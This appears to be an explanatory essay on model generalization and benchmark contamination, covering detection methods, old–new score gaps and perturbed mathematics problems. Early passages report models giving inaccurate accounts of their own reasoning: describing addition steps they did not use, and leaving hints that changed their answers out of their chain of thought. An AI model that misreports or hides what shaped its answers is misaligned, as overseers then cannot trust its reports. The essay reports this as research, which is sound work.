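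When people explain a choice, they can also leave out something that affected it. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of people, and the pair on the far left by 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. The experimenters detected its effect by comparing choices across positions, without relying on the reasons people gave.

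Such checks can also show that people know more than expected. In *Learning strategies in amnesia*, people with and without amnesia had good explicit knowledge of the structure of a learning task. This is evidence against the idea that the patients had learned only through a system whose contents they couldn't report.

Language models can misreport how they do arithmetic, much as Reber's participants misreported the grammar. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. People usually explain addition this way, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from their writing.

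A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can help produce that answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. To measure how much this reasoning leaves out, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

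Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) got much more favorable results with a different measure. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that repeatedly answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, must be responding to something its arguments omit. They found this contradiction in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

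The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. Chen and colleagues added an influence that the model could use without writing anything down, while Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions that arose without an added influence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found later in 2025 that models nearly always showed their use of a hint when it was too complicated to use without written reasoning. These models are old, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. But the comparison suggests written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve the problem without it.

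Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered school mathematics problems correctly with none of their written reasoning available. The models might have calculated the answers internally or remembered them. The study therefore proposes comparing how models answer paraphrased problems with how they answer problems whose meaning has been changed slightly. As with James's letters, though, a correct answer to a changed problem could come from a general rule or from adapting a stored solution.

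Even when a chain of thought guides the answer, it doesn't show how the model produces each step. The edited OLMo-2 wrote every step of the sheep problem correctly up to the last addition, and nothing in the text explains why it then wrote 220. The written steps show the order of the calculation, but other evidence is needed to tell whether a step such as 4 × 20 = 80 comes from lookup, similar examples or a rule.

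## Measuring capability when test items may have been in training

People use benchmark scores to predict how well a model will do on other problems. If the model trained on the test items, the prediction may be too high. The size of the error depends on how closely the training text resembled the test and on how the model generalizes.

### Copies, paraphrases, variants and shared methods

The problem about James's letters can illustrate the main kinds of contamination.

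| In the training text | Example | Text-overlap filter | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The original problem, word for word | Usually catches it | Catches it if there were many copies |
| Paraphrase | "Twice a week, James posts three pages to each of two friends. How many pages is that in a year?" | Usually misses it | Mostly misses it |
| Same-template variant | Maria writes 5-page letters to 4 friends three times a week | Catches it only if long runs of words are the same | Mostly misses it |
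| Problem with the same method | A café throws away 6 rolls a day. How many is that in a year? | Misses it | Misses it |

A text-overlap filter finds test items that share a long run of words with the training data, such as the 13 in a row that OpenAI used for GPT-3. A membership test checks whether the finished model gives a text higher probabilities than it gives similar texts that were not in its training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a broader definition of contamination, under which training on one random half of a benchmark contaminates the other half.

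Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the overlap filters miss. They searched the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, meaning training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. Using another language model to judge the candidates, they found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The best filter would have removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. All the filters together would have removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. However, the Olmo team had already filtered this data, which may have removed the duplicates that were easiest to catch.

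This definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which many programming tutorials explain, and a model that learned it from a tutorial has learned something useful. The judge's mistakes could also inflate the Codeforces figure, because a problem counts as duplicated if even one of its 100 closest matches is a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, and its errors were independent, 63% of problems without a duplicate would appear to have one. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs to reduce this risk. The MBPP result is less vulnerable to such errors, since about 40% of the candidates were duplicates.

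Membership tests work well only when a model has seen many exact copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on ordinary text plus a small number of test items. They randomly chose whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table shows how often the best of four membership tests scored a random inserted question higher than a random omitted one. Guessing would give 50%. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the model is the larger one, trained on 500 billion tokens.

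| Copies in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted question scored higher | 58% | 73% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

A negative result on a contamination test doesn't rule out a few copies of the test items in the training data, just as a model's failure to recite a passage doesn't show that the passage had no influence. Benchmark authors can make contamination easier to detect by preparing the questions before release. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes rewording them to give them a hidden statistical pattern, and later testing whether a model has learned that pattern.

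### The old–new gap

An evaluator who can't search the training data can write new test items and compare a model's scores on the old and new items. The old–new gap is the difference in performance between items the model saw in training and comparable items it didn't see. But if the new items are harder, the model will do worse on them even if it never saw the old ones in training.

A model trained before the old items came out provides a check on difficulty. The scores in this example are invented.

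| | Released items | Fresh items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Older model, trained before the release | 70 | 66 | 4 |

The older model saw neither set, so its 4-point gap suggests that the fresh items are somewhat harder. If the extra difficulty also costs the new model 4 points, exposure accounts for the other 6:

(90 − 80) − (70 − 66) = 6

This assumes that the older model had no exposure to the released items and that the new model had none to the fresh items or close variants of them. It also assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when their scores are so far apart. If it reduces the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for both, the new model would have scored about 83 on the released items without exposure, so exposure accounts for about 7 points. The estimate could be much further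 off if the hardest fresh items are harder than the hardest released ones, because the scores of an older model that fails all of these items would not reflect the difference.

The 6-point estimate could also be due to chance. With 500 items in each set, its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13 if the four scores vary independently.

Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Greater difficulty probably didn't cause these drops, because people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K, and two models trained on text from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets. The leading models of the time had little or no gap. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems,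 so it wasn't only repeating stored answers.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a related test that compares benchmarks to detect rises in scores on one of them after its release.

Developers can deal with difficulty more directly by inserting some test items into the training data at random. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose using these items to correct the final score. For each test item, their combined method estimates the probability q that the model saw it and the probability r that the model would have answered correctly anyway. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the item's corrected score is

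q·r + (1 − q)·y

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, but there is a 90% chance that the question was in its training data and a 40% chance that it would have answered correctly without having trained on it. The item then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1.

This correction was tested with the Hubble models on simulated MMLU tests in which the model had seen 30% of the questions. When the seen questions were chosen at random and each had 64 or 256 copies in the training data, the correction reduced the typical error in the score from 13.1 points to 1.8. When the model had seen mainly hard questions, the correction reduced the error only from 29.2 points to 15.4. In that case, giving less weight to questions that the model had probably seen left an error of 22.3 points, because the remaining questions were too easy. The simulations included only exact copies, so they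 don't show how well the correction works for paraphrases.

### What a gap of zero can hide

A model without an old–new gap may still be relying on stored examples. Suppose an exemplar model chooses a solution method by comparing a test problem with stored problems. The test problem's similarities to stored problems that need the right method add up to 16, and its similarities to the others add up to 1. With γ = 1, the model chooses the right method with probability 16/17, or 94.1%. If the test problem was also in training, its perfect match with the stored copy adds 1 to the first sum, and the probability rises to 17/18, or 94.4%. An evaluator would need about 80,000 old problems and 80,000 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

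Conversely, a gap doesn't exclude a rule, since a model can know a general method and also remember particular answers.

The gap can also be zero when a model has been exposed to test items. For each of three benchmarks, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on one half and tested it on both halves. The training data included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and MuSR (reasoning problems based on stories).

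| Training data | Accuracy before | Trained half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, regenerated stories | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

Training on exact copies of half the MuSR items raised accuracy by more than 20 points, but the gap in accuracy between those items and the other half was only 0.6 points. An evaluator who used the other half as fresh items for comparison would have found no sign of contamination. The ZebraLogic results are less clear because Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of that benchmark.

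Whether the gain on the other half counts as inflation depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Students who practice on past exams get better at that kind of exam. Olmo 3 got better at MuSR problems, but this doesn't mean it got better at reasoning in general. After the MuSR training, its accuracy on another set of mysteries, TrueDetective, stayed near 28%. That was close to guessing from the start, so it is only weak evidence that the improvement didn't transfer. But training on MBPP duplicates raised accuracy on another programming benchmark, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

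In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of MuSR problems, four for each problem in one half of the benchmark. They had estimated that duplicates of an MBPP problem occur naturally at about this rate. In all three models they tried, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after ordinary training. But MuSR-style problems made up 5% of the training examples, so the models also had a lot of practice with that style.

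### When exposure fails to generalize

Other experiments found that models gained little beyond the items they had seen. In the Hubble experiment, including a question just once in the training data raised accuracy on such questions in three benchmarks. But training on part of a benchmark mostly didn't help with the rest of it, and on one benchmark accuracy on the unseen questions fell. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions did no better on the original questions.

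Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even heavily contaminated models scored practically zero, as expected if they were recalling memorized text verbatim. But uncontaminated models also scored practically zero on these versions. The test could therefore show that the models hadn't learned to solve MATH problems, but not whether they had learned anything short of that.

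Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. Olmo 3 could already solve two thirds of the MuSR problems before it trained on many worked solutions to similar ones. The Hubble models saw a few questions scattered among billions of words of other text. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had at most 344 million weights and were too small to solve any version of the competition problems.

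The effect of contamination also depends on when in training the test items appear. Wei and colleagues found that a Hubble model no longer retained items that had appeared only in the first quarter of training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that enough training on new text can remove the measurable effect of even 12 repetitions of a question.

Exposure to test items late in training can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on data that included three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on a similar amount of clean data. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so a high score alone isn't a sign of contamination.

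Schaeffer and colleagues also found that making a model's choice of words more random harms recited answers more than calculated ones. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models. It reduced those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, since one wrong word can make the rest of a recited solution go wrong.

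### The similarity gradient

Comparing accuracy on old and new test items ignores differences in how closely the new items resemble the training data. The similarity gradient is accuracy plotted against a test item's closeness to the nearest training item, with difficulty controlled.

The next table shows the gradients of four invented learners. The first three have a 20% chance of guessing correctly when memory doesn't help. The exemplar learners' accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8·exp(−c·d), where d is the distance to the nearest training problem. The rule user gets 4% of problems wrong.

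| Learner | Exact copy (d = 0) | Paraphrase (d = 0.25) | Same template (d = 0.5) | Same method only (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim lookup | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Exemplars, c = 2 | 100% | 69% | 49% | 31% |
| Exemplars, c = 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Rule | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Accuracy drops suddenly under verbatim lookup and gradually for the exemplar learner with c = 2. With c = 0.1, the exemplar learner performs almost like the rule user, and the two differ clearly only on problems much less like the training data. At a distance of 3, the exemplar learner's accuracy is 79%, while the rule user's is still 96% if the rule applies there.

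Evaluators need to control for difficulty, because easy problems often have more close matches in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. Even a model that used only rules would then do better on problems with close matches, because those problems tend to be easier. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing problems that are equally hard for people or for models without exposure to the matches. Developers can also insert duplicates of randomly chosen problems into the training data, so that duplication doesn't depend on difficulty.

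The result also depends on how one measures closeness. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The closest training item by this measure was a semantic duplicate for only 28% of Codeforces problems, although 76% had a duplicate among the closest 100. Distance to the single nearest item can also be misleading because exemplar models add up similarities, so ten fairly similar problems may help more than one very similar problem.

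*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows that models improve when developers select pretraining text that resembles benchmark questions. We can't tell from this whether the models use exemplars, because similar text can also teach a general method.

### Rewritten and templated mathematics problems

Most evaluators can't measure how far a test problem is from a commercial model's training data, but they can make smaller or larger changes to a public problem. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest MATH problems. They wrote two versions of each problem, one that the original method could still solve and one that it couldn't. Both versions kept most of the original wording but had a new answer.

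| Model | Original | Same method works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The strongest models did about equally well on the originals and on the versions that needed the same method, so looking up whole answers can't be the main explanation for their scores. The drop in the last column is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues deliberately made those problems more difficult, so they examined the errors. In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random to present, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The changed problem also requires the second presenter to sit between the first and third, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes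 ignored the new condition and answered 1/12. From 20 wrong answers by o1-mini, Huang and colleagues estimated that about 40% of its errors came from applying remembered methods or assumptions that no longer fitted.

MetaMath shows the effects of exposure more clearly. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. On altered versions that needed the same method, it solved 7.3% of the training-set problems and 7.8% of the test-set problems. The two sets therefore seem about equally hard for it, and the 27-point difference on the originals probably comes from having trained on the training-set problems.

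An earlier benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, became well known for suggesting that language models couldn't really reason. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues created 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models and reported that accuracy consistently fell on the variants.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison with 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant in four of the eight. They found signs of reliance on learned patterns in two models, while others seemed to have trouble with arithmetic or the prompt format. A drop that isn't significant could still be real, especially with only 100 original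 problems, but the results don't support a general conclusion about whether language models reason.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models that Długosz and colleagues tested all had fewer than 30 billion weights, and by early 2025 the strongest models had mostly stopped losing accuracy when only the numbers in a problem changed. Leading models' reported scores on GSM8K had already passed 95% by June 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, so school problems are no longer a useful measure of their mathematical ability.

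### Dated problems and retired benchmarks

Contests provide new problems every year, and people's scores can be used to measure how hard those problems are. *MathArena* (2025) compares language models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students. It adjusts for changes in difficulty by matching scores that put people at the same rank in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. A model can't have seen a contest held after it was trained, but the new problems may closely resemble old ones.

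Exposure can also change how models compare. In the forecasting experiment in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), language models estimated the probability of various events. Models that run on developers' servers had a 35.8% advantage over models that people can run on their own computers. The advantage fell to 8.9% when the comparison included only events after the models' training data ended, so much of the original advantage apparently came from training data that included the outcomes.

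Developers sometimes stop using a benchmark because its items may have been in training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from public code repositories. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original solution or details of the problem description for some tasks, occasionally word for word.

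OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Such flaws can increase the advantage of having seen a task in training. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for, so a programmer who knew how to fix the problem but hadn't seen the original solution could easily have failed. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

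OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks, since only about 70% were sound. It may have passed them without having seen them in training, because some had tests that accepted incomplete solutions.

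### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is the extreme case of a fresh test item, because the training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

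Claude couldn't have looked up this proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It may have learned from its training data that most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true, but that doesn't help much with proving it. Claude could still have combined arguments similar to ones it had seen, as mathematicians often do, and a new combination of known arguments can be a major discovery. The proof therefore shows that the model can do far more than repeat stored solutions, but not whether it generalized by rules or by similarity. It also doesn't measure what Claude can do alone, because Levent Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

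Another result from 2026, on 3SUM, is closer to a critical item. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard method takes time proportional to the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams brought it down to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), by simplifying and strengthening a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. A model that only repeated the conclusion of the most similar texts would have answered that no such algorithm exists.

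These results show that models can sometimes solve problems of this kind, but not how often. Measuring a success rate would require choosing a list of open problems in advance and reporting the failures as well as the successes.

### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to know how a model generalizes can follow four steps:

1. Name the rival hypotheses. The model might look up answers, adapt solutions to similar problems, or apply a general method. The fresh problems might also just be harder.
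2. Simulate a learner for each hypothesis on the planned test items, and check that the analysis can identify which learner produced the answers, as in a model-recovery test.
3. Choose items on which the hypotheses make different predictions, and match them for difficulty. In the similarity-gradient example, the rule user and the exemplar learner with c = 0.1 both score 96% on same-template variants, so these can't tell them apart. To have an 80% chance of rejecting the rule if the learner really uses exemplars, the evaluator would need about 280 problems at a distance of 1, but only about 25 at a distance of 3.
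4. Report accuracy separately for exact copies, paraphrases, same-template variants and problems that share only a method. Include the number of items at each level, the margin of error, and which training data the evaluator was able to search.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) also recommends keeping some items private for later tests and checking whether a benchmark's source material is already common in training data.

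Evaluators often need to know only which tasks a model can do, not how it does them. An insurance company that wants a model to sort claims can test it on a random sample of recent, private claims. If future claims are similar, the model's accuracy on the sample is a good estimate of its accuracy in use, whether it applies rules or compares claims with stored examples.

The mechanism matters more when the company wants to use the model on claims unlike those in its tests. Suppose a new law changes how the company must treat water damage, but the claims look the same as before. A model that applies the new rule will change its decisions, while one that relies on similar past claims may keep following the old law.
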